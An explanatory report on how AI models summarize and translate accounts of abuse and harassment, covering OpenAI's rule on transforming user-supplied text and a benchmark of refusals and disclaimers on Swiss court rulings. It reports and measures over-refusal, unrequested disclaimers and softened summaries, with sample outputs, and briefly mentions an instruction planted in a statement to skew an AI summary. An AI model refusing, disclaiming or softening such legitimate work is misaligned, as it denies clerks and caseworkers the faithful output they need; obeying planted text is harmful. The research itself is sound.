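# How AI summarizers should handle content describing abuse or harassment

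## What a summarizer must get right about an account of abuse

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, summarize, translate and analyze documents, including some that describe sexual abuse or harassment, such as court rulings, news reports, interviews with survivors, complaints to an employer and the abusive messages themselves. A model can fail on this material in ways that rarely arise with a sales report. It may refuse the task or begin its answer with a warning. It may make the act sound milder than the document does, or leave out who committed it. It may also repeat an insult, or a detail that identifies the victim, to readers who needed neither.

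Many kinds of people ask for summaries or translations of accounts of abuse. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein et al., 2026) explains that clerks and magistrates at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, who handle detailed descriptions of sexual offences daily, draft translations and summaries with models that run on the court's own machines. Journalists condense rulings. Archivists and historians want old testimony in a language they can read. Caseworkers in personnel departments or asylum offices have to review long interviews, and victims may want a record of several hundred messages without rereading them all. Content moderators often need a translation before they, or an automatic classifier, can tell whether a post is abusive. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) studies translation for automatic classification and names refusal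 as a key risk, because the classifier has nothing to classify when the model will not translate a toxic post.

The document, message or transcript in such a request is the source text. Summarizing, translating, classifying or reformatting it is a transformation task, unlike writing something new. The tasks differ in what they allow.

A translation has to keep everything, including insults and contradictions, because its reader usually cannot consult the original. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, gives the example of legal testimony about an assault, which a court expects to contain offensive language and needs translated accurately. Tekgürler also points out that readers notice mistranslations but may not notice when a long document is missing a sentence that the model declined to translate.

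What a summary should keep depends on what the reader will do with it. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three small commercial models summarize 2,000 news articles at roughly half length. According to other models that judged the results, the summaries often dropped substantive content and often stated contested claims as facts by leaving out attributions such as "police said". In a report of abuse, leaving out the attribution can make someone who has not been tried appear guilty.

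An analysis adds a judgement that the source text does not contain, such as that a message amounts to harassment, or that a complainant (a person who has reported an offence on which no court has yet ruled) has given a consistent account. A reader can check a translation line by line against the original, but to check a judgement, the reader also needs the reasons for it.

### Three aims

Faithfulness means that the output contains only what the source text supports and keeps the facts that matter to the reader's purpose. Looking for contradictions tests only the first half of this definition, because an omission doesn't contradict the source. Park and colleagues also had their models retell the articles as stories. Among the stories about events more serious than trade or sports, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the source. In 34% of these, at least one judge model still detected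 a change in who did what to whom or in what caused what. Two judges agreed on such a change in only 27 of the 562, so the exact rate is uncertain, but looking for contradictions does miss some of these changes.

Re-amplification means repeating abusive or degrading material in a way that spreads it further or makes it more prominent. If a summary opens with an insult that one man sent to one woman, a dozen more people might read it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists the related risk that a model shares inaccurate and damaging information about a person and social media amplifies it. Repeating accurate information, such as a victim's address or the wording of a slur, can do the same kind of damage.

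The third aim is the victim's dignity, which covers privacy, accurate blame and the absence of degrading detail. Annotators who labeled news reports of violence in the workshops behind *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) listed good practices that include active sentences stressing the perpetrator's responsibility and portrayals of the victim as someone who acts. They marked sensational language and wording that excuses the perpetrator as faults.

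These aims conflict most clearly over quotation, where the right choice depends more on the reader's purpose than on the source text. An employment tribunal deciding whether a text message was abusive needs the exact words as evidence, so a faithful summary must quote them. A manager who only needs to know that a complaint exists can do without them. The same is true of names, which an investigator needs but people at a staff meeting do not.

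A summary can usually say who did what and still be fair to a person who denies the allegation. When these aims seem to conflict, the cause is mostly bad drafting. For example, "She says that her manager held her by the waist" names the person who acted and still presents the act as her allegation.

A summary that turns an assault into an "incident" misreports the source and belittles what happened to the victim, so avoiding mild or evasive wording serves both faithfulness and dignity. The problem is older than language models. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites research on English translations of Iranian women's fiction, where softening or censoring sexist language can erase the domestic violence that the novelists depicted.

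### One complaint and six summaries

The following complaint is fictional.

> I am 34 and the only night pharmacist at the Quay Street branch. On 12 March, after the stock count, my manager, Martin Dellow, put his hand on my waist and asked me to come home with him. I said, "No. Take your hand off me." He kept hold of me until Ana Prieto, who drives the delivery van, walked in and told him to stop. That night he texted me: "You're a stuck-up cow and nobody here can stand you." The week after, he cut my shifts from five to two. He knows I need the money, because my husband is having treatment at St Anne's. Mr Dellow has told HR that he touched my arm to get past me and that the shifts changed because of the budget.

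Suppose that a caseworker in the personnel department asks a model for a short summary. It will go to three senior managers, who must decide whether to open an investigation. They do not need to know yet who the people are. The model might answer:

> I'm sorry, but I can't summarize content that describes sexual harassment.

In a refusal, the model declines the task because of the content, and the caseworker has nothing to send. Refusing is sometimes right, but it is over-refusal when the request is legitimate and the model's own rules allow it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) treats refusal as intended behavior and over-refusal as an error, such as declining to translate a sensitive sentence or analyze its sentiment. Tekgürler encountered over-refusal while translating the memoir of an Ottoman prisoner of war with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model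 since replaced by newer ones. After two attempts, 174 of 755 sentences remained blocked. In one of them, a man accuses another of violating a young woman, and the safety filter had rated the accusation as highly severe "sexually explicit" content.

A second model does the work but adds something:

> This text describes distressing behavior. If you have experienced harassment, support is available. A pharmacist says her manager put his hand on her waist, kept hold of her after she said no, sent her an insulting text and cut her shifts. A witness told him to stop. He disputes her account of the touching and says her shifts were cut because of the budget.

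Summarizers should not add disclaimers, such as warnings, comments or helpline notices, that nobody asked for. A distressed person reading about their own case may welcome a helpline number, but a caseworker has to delete it. Wuhrmann and colleagues, who counted refusals and disclaimers separately on real rulings, raise a more serious objection, that court staff may take such comments as an attempt to influence how they evaluate the case.

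> A pharmacist reports an uncomfortable interaction with her manager after a stock count, followed by an unfriendly text and a disagreement about shifts. The manager sees the matter differently.

This one is softened, meaning that it replaces explicit words with milder ones or omits them. The hand on the waist and the "no" are gone, so the three managers could reasonably conclude that someone had told an awkward joke. Models soften text without being told to. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences from the web, many of them with slurs or obscenities, three times each. It refused only 232 times in 70,041. But when linguists rated a sample on a four-step scale from polite to taboo, the paraphrases of taboo sentences were 1.7 steps milder on average, and those of derogatory sentences 0.87 steps milder. The model is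 old and the sentences were not accounts of abuse, so these figures do not predict how often a model would soften a complaint, but they do show that a model can soften a lot of text even when it rarely refuses.

> A pharmacist was touched on the waist after a stock count. Her refusal was ignored until a witness stepped in. An insulting text was sent and her shifts were cut. The allegations are disputed.

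This summary reports the acts but leaves out the manager who committed them, an omission called agent deletion. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", against the alternative "police officers shot and killed him". Checking for passive verbs will not catch every case. Park and colleagues describe a news report of a man who allegedly raped his former partner. One model retold it entirely in active sentences, but wrote that a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", which makes the conversation the subject instead of the man.

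In that study, agent deletion was rare in the summaries and about six times as common in the stories. This is fairly reassuring for plain summarizing, but less so for anyone who asks for a case study or a narrative version of a complaint, particularly since the "neutral observer" narrator played down the perpetrator's responsibility more often than any other narrator.

> The only night pharmacist at Quay Street, who is 34 and whose husband is having treatment at St Anne's, says Martin Dellow held her by the waist after she said no, until Ana Prieto told him to stop. He then called her "a stuck-up cow" in a text and cut her shifts. Mr Dellow says he touched her arm to get past and cut her shifts because of the budget.

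Everything in this version is faithful to the complaint, but it should not repeat the insult or include enough personal detail for any colleague to work out who complained. The branch and the night shift are enough to identify her. Her husband's hospital treatment explains why losing shifts hurt her, but the managers don't need to know about it to decide whether to investigate.

> A pharmacist says that on 12 March her manager put his hand on her waist and asked her to come home with him. She says that she refused and told him to take his hand away, and that he kept hold of her until a witness told him to stop. She also says that he sent her an insulting text that night and cut her shifts from five to two the following week. The manager says that he touched her arm to get past her and that the shifts changed because of the budget.

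This summary is the good one for these readers. It makes clear who is said to have done what, includes her "no" and the witness, and gives his answer to both points. It would fail as a translation, and it would not be detailed enough for an investigator, who needs the names and the wording of the text message.

### Why a model may react to the source text

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on many harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The training does not mark which part of each request is harmful. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, from which a model may also learn to link refusal with "create a video" and "can you help me". They removed the harmful wording from such training requests and gave the harmless remainder to a small open model. It refused about 4% of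 these before safety training and 71% afterwards, even though the training had included ordinary requests with helpful answers. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested small open models and found that sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime raised refusal most, even in harmless prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the stock phrases in training refusals seem to make this sensitivity to surface cues worse. The request in the caseworker's prompt is a few words long, and the rest is a complaint full of words that the model has learned to associate with refusing. Larger commercial models may separate the request from the complaint better, but the confusion comes from how the training works.

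Some researchers want models to react to the source text. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) paired 1,357 harmful texts with nine innocent tasks, including translation and summarizing, and counted harmful output as a failure. Translation did worst, with harmful output in about half of the cases on average across nine models. The researchers appeal to a professional code that, as they read it, requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest.

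The argument is a good one for their material. An uncensored model had written the texts as answers to harmful questions, and instructions for making a weapon are as dangerous in French as in English. A complaint about a manager is different, because it reports harm without giving anyone the means to cause it. But Chu and colleagues let an automatic moderation filter decide which outputs were harmful, and such a filter can fail in the same way that Tekgürler's did. Training a model to do well on such a test could easily produce one that refuses the pharmacist. Transforming whatever the user pastes in is also risky, because Martin Dellow could ask for his text message in better Spanish before he sends it to someone else.

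## OpenAI's rule on transforming text the user supplies

A developer can't review each request as it arrives, so it must decide in advance how a model should handle abusive or explicit text that a user pastes in. The rule in OpenAI's published Model Spec is, in essence, to transform the text as the user asks. OpenAI concedes that the models in its products do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### From "never refuse" to a rule with limits

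OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) announced the first draft in May 2024. The draft, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), had six rules, including protecting people's privacy and not responding with content that is "not safe for work". Applied strictly, those two rules would stop a model from translating most judgments on sexual offences, but the draft made an exception that the model should never refuse to transform or analyze text the user had supplied. OpenAI intended the draft to guide researchers and the labelers who produce training data, though it had not yet used the document in that form.

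Taken literally, "never" meant that a user could paste in sexual material about a child and have the model rewrite it. OpenAI closed that gap in the second version, published in February 2025. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz outlines it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that version sorts disallowed content into three tiers and rules out transformation only for sexual content involving minors. It already had the heading that OpenAI kept in October 2025, "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content". Under that heading in the October 2025 text, OpenAI tells the model to comply with "limited requests" to translate, paraphrase, summarize, classify, encode, format or correct what the user has provided, but does not define "limited".

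OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the new version around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the company's red lines unchanged. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German summary of the revision for IT professionals, reports no change to the transformation rule. The rule has therefore probably survived, but its wording may have changed. The details below are from the October 2025 version.

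### What the tiers contain

The rule matters only for text that the model would otherwise have to avoid writing.

| Tier | Examples | May the model write it on request? | May the model transform the user's own copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No | No |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for causing harm; sensitive personal data | No, whatever the purpose | Yes |
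| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore, depictions of non-consensual sexual activity | Only in suitable contexts, such as news, history or science | Yes |

One document can contain material from several tiers. A judgment on the rape of an adult usually describes the act, which is sensitive content, and may also report the victim's medical history, which is restricted. In the pharmacist's complaint, hardly any rule would restrict the description of the hand on her waist, but her husband's hospital treatment is sensitive personal data about someone who isn't a party to the dispute.

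Insults and slurs fall under separate rules. OpenAI tells models to avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals unless a user explicitly asks for it. Users cannot override the rule against hateful content about protected groups, but a model may reproduce such content from an objective point of view for critical, analytical or educational purposes, so an analysis of a harassing message can quote the slur in it.

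The transformation rule has "root" authority, the highest rank in the Spec, which neither developers nor users can override. It presumably needs that rank because it makes an exception to the rules on dangerous information and privacy, which also have root authority.

### What the exception leaves out

The model may work only with what the user supplied. It may not add disallowed material, fill in missing parts or correct instructions that are meant to cause harm. The ban on filling in missing parts is important for court rulings because courts often replace names with initials. A model that guessed who "A." is would add personal data that the user's text does not contain.

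The rule forbids additions but doesn't address omissions, so it covers only half of faithfulness. A summary that reduced the pharmacist's complaint to "an uncomfortable interaction" would not break the rule.

OpenAI's policies on anything other than restricted or sensitive content still apply when a model transforms text the user supplies. If Martin Dellow pastes in his insulting text message and asks for a Spanish translation without saying why, the model should probably provide it. OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to question users about their purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. But if he adds that he will keep sending such messages until the recipient withdraws her complaint, the model must refuse, because he has announced something that is illegal in many places. The weakness of this approach is that a harasser who doesn't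 mention his plans gets his translation.

The 2026 version gives the model a milder option than refusing. Mowshowitz quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should let the user decide. One sentence about how the message might look to an investigator would be reasonable for Dellow, but a nuisance to the caseworker who needs the message translated as evidence.

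The exception applies to information, not to actions. If Dellow used an AI agent with access to his email, the exception would let the agent translate the message but wouldn't authorize sending it.

OpenAI also instructs models to treat any commands inside quoted or attached text as information. Otherwise, a man accused of harassment could skew a summary of his written statement by adding a line that tells AI systems to describe the matter as a misunderstanding. When a user pastes in a statement without quotation marks, the model has to work out where the request ends and the statement begins, which refusal training tends to make harder.

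### A pasted ruling, a link and a child victim

Suppose a lawyer pastes in the full text of a ruling that convicts a man of raping an adult, and asks for a German translation and a half-page summary. The model should do both, and the translation may include the explicit findings because all of its content comes from the text she supplied. The same would apply if she uploaded the ruling as a file.

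If she gives only a web address, the exception no longer applies, because the model may not use links, references or titles to retrieve disallowed content. The model can still summarize the ruling, because the sensitive tier allows descriptions of non-consensual acts in suitable contexts, and a court ruling is surely one of them. Personal data is harder, because it is restricted content, which has no such allowance, and OpenAI applies its privacy rule even to information already online. The model should therefore leave the victim's medical history out of the summary. A full translation is the most doubtful, because it would reproduce everything in the ruling.

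The distinction makes more sense when the user doesn't have the text, because a model with web access could otherwise give the contents of a leaked case file to someone who has only its title. It looks arbitrary when the ruling is on a court's public website and the lawyer could copy it in a minute. The best response to the lawyer is to ask them to paste in or upload the ruling.

If the victim was a child, the model may not reproduce graphic descriptions of the abuse even when the user supplies the ruling, because the prohibited tier has no exception for transformation or for lawyers and judges. The model may still discuss such abuse without graphic detail in educational contexts, and OpenAI expressly includes references to rape or abuse when people recount harm, provided the tone stays factual. A summary that gives the charge, verdict and sentence without describing the acts fits the purpose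 of that allowance, though OpenAI's text does not mention court rulings. A complete translation falls outside the allowance because judges often have to describe the acts to establish which offence was committed. A prosecutor would need a human translator or another tool for those passages.

OpenAI also wants the model to say explicitly when it cannot carry out part of an instruction, and then do the rest. Here it could translate the procedural history, the legal reasoning and the sentence, and mark each omission. An unmarked omission would be worse than a refusal, because the prosecutor would think the translation was complete. But the Spec tells a model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict, which could lead a hesitant model to refuse to translate the whole ruling.

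### How much risk a transformation adds

OpenAI defends the exception mainly by arguing that transforming a text adds little risk if the user already has it. It adds that many other tools can encode, format, spell-check or translate the same text, and that content moderators and annotators have legitimate reasons to ask. The argument is hard to fault for a court clerk reading a translation of a case file. Refusing her request would protect no one, because the file already contains everything she learns and nobody else sees the output.

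But the argument covers only what the user gains, and publishing the output gives other people access too. Few people will read a Dutch judgment on a court's website, but a short English summary on a social network may reach the victim's colleagues. Unlike newsrooms, most private users have no code for deciding what to leave out when they publish.

The argument is also weaker for large collections. Someone who has 10,000 anonymized rulings cannot read them all, but a model could extract each victim's age, occupation, town and relationship to the offender into one table. The table would make it much easier to identify unnamed victims by combining details that are harmless individually, which is called jigsaw identification. A researcher studying sentencing might want almost the same table.

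The point about other tools doesn't fully cover this case either. OpenAI's examples are mechanical tasks and translation, but the exception also covers summarizing and classifying, which until recently took a human reader. Anyone can now download an open-weight model that does both, but many people don't look beyond ChatGPT, so a refusal would still prevent some misuse.

The hardest case is a user who wants to find someone. An editor might ask a model to "list every detail in this ruling that could reveal who the victim is" in order to delete those details, but a friend of the convicted man could make the same request to track her down. The answer would contain only information from the ruling. If the user then asked for her name, the exception would no longer apply and the request would fall under the privacy rule. A model that follows the Spec would therefore probably list the details but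 refuse to name her, although the list may give a determined searcher most of what they need.

### The alumni directory

One example in the Spec leaves other people's privacy to the user. A user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with each person's name, class year and phone number. The model should provide the spreadsheet, and refusing counts as a violation. In another example, a user asks the model to gather the home addresses and phone numbers of a company's employees, which it must not provide even if they have leaked online. The phone numbers may be equally private in both examples, but in the first the user supplied them.

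The alumni never agreed to have their details put in a spreadsheet. OpenAI says the model should assume the user has the right to provide the file, because the company's terms of use forbid violating other people's rights. If that assumption is wrong for an alumni directory, the result is probably some unwanted calls. The harm is much greater if it is wrong for a personnel department's file of harassment complaints. A caseworker may need the complainants' names and phone numbers to arrange interviews, but an accused manager who received the file by mistake could make the same request with the same file and use the details to put pressure on the complainants.

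The exception doesn't override applicable law, so where the law forbids publishing a complainant's name, the model should leave it out of a text meant for publication. When only the law requires an omission, OpenAI wants the model to tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. Developers can also protect people. For example, a company that sells software to personnel departments can instruct the model to replace names with roles in every summary. A user can't cancel that instruction, because developers outrank users in the Spec.

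The 2026 revision pays more attention to who will read the output. KIberblick describes a new principle of "contextual integrity", which holds that information suited to a private reply may be out of place in an email, a chat message or a document. In OpenAI's example, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. By the same reasoning, a memo to senior managers should not mention that the pharmacist's husband is being treated in hospital. But the principle belongs to a section on how models use memories and other context, and the example concerns the user's own secret, so applying the principle to a stranger in a pasted document extends it beyond OpenAI's example.

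The new value of "care" might support that step. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains it as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which should include a complainant who never spoke to the model. The practical effect is hard to predict. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, and a file of harassment complaints is a difficult case.

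### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has no equivalent of the transformation rule. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on generating child sexual abuse material, but otherwise it mostly directs Claude to weigh considerations such as how likely and severe a harm is and how much difference Claude's help makes. This last consideration resembles OpenAI's argument about added risk, but Claude can weigh it against the interests of the victim and of later readers. The constitution gives no specific guidance on summarizing accounts of abuse, but its principle that Claude should not deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise applies to summaries that soften the account.

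Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy prohibits Claude's users from generating sexually explicit content or sexualizing minors, and has no separate rule for summaries of rulings or testimony. The company's guidelines for organizations that serve minors cover age checks, filtering and monitoring to protect children who use a product. They do not cover documents in which a child is the victim.

Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app prohibit explicit descriptions of sexual violence but make allowances for educational, documentary, artistic and scientific contexts. A summary of a ruling could well count as documentary. The guidelines don't specify whether it matters that the user supplied the text.

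OpenAI's approach lets the lawyer with the pasted ruling predict how the model will respond. A model that relies on judgement or context may handle the file of complaints better because it can consider the complainants, but it also has more discretion to refuse the lawyer.

### Filters outside the model

Even when the rules allow a task, the user may not receive the result. Many AI products run separate classifiers, programs that score text for categories such as sexual or violent content. One may check the prompt before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. If the score exceeds a threshold, the product blocks the text. These classifiers usually score only the text itself, regardless of whether the user supplied it or needs it for a trial. For this reason, Google's filter blocked sentences of the Ottoman memoir that Tekgürler was translating.

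OpenAI reserves the right to block specific requests and monitor for unusual activity, and treats these measures as outside the scope of the Spec. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, say the company also gives developers moderation tools, so an app built on its models may have another filter with different settings. They also warn that people who circumvent safeguards may lose access. A translator who rewords a blocked passage to get it through could therefore risk losing access, even if the Spec allows the translation.

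A filter that seems accurate on single messages can still leave gaps in most translations of long documents. Suppose a program translates a ruling in 100 passages and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of such passages. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passage will be missing is about 63%.

Rulings about children are probably the most likely to trigger a false alarm. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with measures that interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help. These measures are valuable against offenders, but if a similar system mistook a ruling for abuse material, a prosecutor could receive a notice meant for offenders.

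Users often can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped their request, although the remedies differ. Explaining the purpose may get a model to comply, but it won't change a filter's score for the passage. An organization that runs a model on its own machines, as the Swiss Federal Supreme Court does, avoids the vendor's external filters but not any tendency to refuse that the model learned in training.

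## Court rulings on sexual offences at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs its own models because data protection requirements bar it from sending case files to a vendor. It is the country's highest court, with 40 judges, more than 170 clerks and 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026). In 2025 the court introduced ChatTF, an in-house alternative to ChatGPT, and translation is an obvious use for it. As Schmid and Hürlimann explain in *Can AI bridge Switzerland's legal language gap?*, the court publishes each decision in the language of the original proceedings (German, French or Italian), so a clerk who works in French often needs rulings that exist only in German.

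*Künstliche Intelligenz in der Gerichtsbarkeit* (Brunner, 2025), a talk by the court's head of IT, lists the rules for staff. They should prefer open models, which run on the court's own machines, and can type names and details into them freely. Before using a commercial model such as ChatGPT or Gemini, they must remove all sensitive information. ChatTF helps them do this, but software of this kind misses things. The best model Brunner reports for anonymizing the court's rulings finds about 92% of what it should. A clerk with a rape case will therefore normally use an open model. *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court* (Brunner, 2026) names two of the court's open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Swiss model Apertus.

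The court limits AI to narrow tasks. Staff must complete training before they get access to ChatTF, and a legal professional always makes the decision. "Drafting" is forbidden, which presumably refers to judgments, since staff do use the models for draft translations. They know the languages, so they can check the translations. Summaries are harder to check, particularly when someone reads one instead of the ruling, and the court's document system already shows AI-written summaries of rulings that had none. Brunner also distinguishes between summaries that give a colleague a first idea of a case and those that the court publishes online, because the risks differ.

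### What refusals and comments do to the work

A refusal is at least easy to notice, and the clerk can then translate the passage herself, try another model or ask again. But a clerk who works on sexual offences will see refusals repeatedly, and on the passages that matter most to the case, while a colleague who handles tax appeals may never see one.

Disclaimers are a stranger problem than refusals, because the clerk still gets her translation. Wuhrmann, Brunner and colleagues print three models' responses to the same request for a summary. Llama refused. Gemma, an open model from Google, first said that the passage described "a horrific act", then summarized it and added a note for distressed readers. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave only the summary.

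Court staff may read such comments as an attempt to influence them, and that concern has some substance here because the passage uses the German verb form for reported speech. "Er habe sie festgehalten" means that, according to somebody, he held her, while "Er hat sie festgehalten" states it as a fact. By calling the act horrific, Gemma treated the claim as true and condemned it, which the court has to avoid doing in an appeal where the accused disputes the facts. Nobody has measured whether such comments influence judges, and one sentence probably wouldn't sway a judge who reads these files every day. Still, a defense lawyer who found the sentence in a case file would have good reason to complain.

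Qwen's answer has a less visible fault in its opening sentence, which states an allegation as fact. English has no matching verb form, so a faithful summary needs a word such as "allegedly". The researchers still describe the answer as clean because they were counting refusals and disclaimers.

### How TF-RefusalBench works

Their test, TF-RefusalBench, appeared in June 2026. To build it, the researchers downloaded more than 15,000 rulings issued since 2000 by the court's criminal law division. Most contained nothing likely to make a model refuse. They kept only paragraphs of more than 1,000 characters that included at least one word from a multilingual list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, which left 648 extracts.

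The researchers then ranked the extracts by severity. Three language models compared pairs of extracts and chose the one that described worse harm. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a model's choice did not count if it changed with the order. After about 12 comparisons per extract, a standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converted the wins and losses into a strength *s* for each extract, such that extract *i* beats extract *j* with probability *s<sub>i</sub>* / (*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*). When the language models' rankings were compared separately, any two placed about 86% of pairs in the same order. The researchers kept the 100 most severe extracts.

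The researchers ranked the extracts by severity, which is a property of the text. Some earlier tests instead kept the extracts that models refused most often, which makes the result depend on the models used for selection. The cut-off at 100 was somewhat less independent of the models, because the researchers justify it by showing that refusals and disclaimers become rare further down the ranking.

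Of the 100 extracts, 71 were in German and 29 in French. The researchers wanted each one in German, French, Italian and English, but most mainstream models refused to translate some of them, so they used Grok 4.3, which has weaker safeguards, and checked a sample of its translations by hand. This produced 400 passages.

Each passage was then used in 13 requests. Six were for translations into the other three languages, with the instruction in either the language of the passage or that of the output. Seven were for summaries, six of them in the other languages on the same pattern and one in the language of the passage. Each model received all 5,200 requests three times and gave 15,600 answers.

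Three other models served as LLM judges. They labelled each answer by majority vote for whether it was a refusal and whether it contained a disclaimer. The researchers did not compare these labels with those of human experts, so the main evidence for them is the agreement between the judges.

Fleiss' kappa measures such agreement after allowing for chance:

κ = (P − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

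Here P is the average share of pairs of judges who gave an answer the same label, and P<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if they labelled at random. The correction is large when a label is rare. If two judges each call a random 7% of answers refusals, they will still agree on 87% of all answers, nearly always because both said "not a refusal". A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was about 0.98 for refusals in Llama's answers. For disclaimers it was between 0.74 and 0.80, which is good but leaves the exact rates somewhat uncertain.

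Another reason to treat the disclaimer rates as approximate is that the judges saw only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. Every passage had more than 1,000 characters, so many translations must have exceeded 1,500, and the judges would have missed a helpline notice at the end of one of these.

### Results for five models

| Model | Refusals, summaries | Refusals, translations | Disclaimers, summaries | Disclaimers, translations |
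|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

A court that measured only refusals would rate Gemma almost as highly as Qwen, but Gemma adds comments that clerks would have to delete from more than a quarter of the translations. GPT-OSS sometimes refuses but never adds comments. Llama and Apertus, which Brunner names as ChatTF's open models, both add disclaimers, and Llama also sometimes refuses.

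Wuhrmann and colleagues conclude that models refuse translations less often than summaries but attach more disclaimers to translations. The refusal pattern holds for both models that refuse, and the disclaimer pattern holds for Llama and Gemma, but Apertus commented slightly more often on summaries.

The output language made a large difference to how often the models added disclaimers or refused. Gemma added disclaimers to 41.2% of its translations into English and 20.2% of those into Italian. For Apertus, the figures were 20.4% and 2.3%. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% into German. The passages were the same in every language, so their content can't explain the gaps. The researchers suspect that developers train models for safety unevenly across languages, which is plausible, but they could not examine the training.

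This matters to anyone who tests a model in English and then uses it in another language. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the Swiss canton of Ticino is introducing an in-house translation system based on Apertus. Its staff mostly need Italian, in which Apertus rarely comments, but they also work with Spanish, Romanian and Ukrainian. The court's figures don't show how Apertus will behave in those three languages.

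Llama and GPT-OSS also refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage rather than the language of the output. The odds of refusal rose by a factor of 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. For GPT-OSS, a 5% chance of refusal with the instruction in the output language would rise to about 12% with the instruction in the passage's language. This is the study's most reliable finding about language because the two requests differ only in the language of the instruction. Clerks translating a German passage into French can therefore make a refusal less likely by writing the instruction in French.

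Chance accounts for much of the rest. According to Wuhrmann and colleagues, differences between runs of the same request explain 27% of the variation in whether a model refused or added a disclaimer. Over three runs, 81.1% of requests never drew a refusal or disclaimer, 6.0% drew one every time, and 12.9% drew one in some runs but not in others. These counts imply that a clerk who gets a refusal or disclaimer and resends the request will get an answer with neither a little more than a third of the time. They also mean that a buyer who tries each request only once can easily rank two similar models in the wrong order.

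### Other tests with supplied documents

Two older studies also gave models harmless requests together with texts they might treat as unsafe. The first, *COVER* (Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues, 2025), used English translations of the Talmud and of hadith, the reports of what the prophet Muhammad said and did. Both collections discuss war, punishment and sexual conduct, and scholars study them every day. The researchers selected passages that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe and tested 13 models on eight tasks using these passages, including translation, summarizing and answering questions.

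Question answering led to far fewer refusals than the other tasks. Without a system prompt, Llama 2 refused 31% of translations and 11% of summaries, but 1% of questions. Citing earlier work, Sullutrone and colleagues explain that developers do most of their safety training on questions, so models learn the limits less well for other tasks. On the Swiss court rulings, however, the models that refused did so more often for summaries than for translations. So the model seems to determine which of these two tasks is refused more often.

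The refusal rates in *COVER* look much higher than the court's, partly because *COVER* generated five answers to each request and counted the request as refused if any of the five was a refusal. By this method, a model that randomly refuses 7% of the time would have a 30% refusal rate. The models are also old, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and Meta's improved quickly over that period. By Llama 3.2, most of the difference between tasks had disappeared.

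The second study, *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025), examined systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a model along with the user's question. Its test set, RagRefuse, has 2,970 combinations of a question with three, five or seven retrieved texts, of which none, some or all are harmful. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful texts rose.

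Most of these harmful texts are answers to requests for help with wrongdoing, such as insider trading, so the rates don't apply to rulings. The design is still relevant because the Swiss court also has a search tool that finds related rulings. A clerk who asks such a system about the deadline for an appeal doesn't choose the passages it retrieves. If some of them describe a rape, the system may refuse to answer her question about dates, leaving her with no idea why.

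### Telling the model where it works

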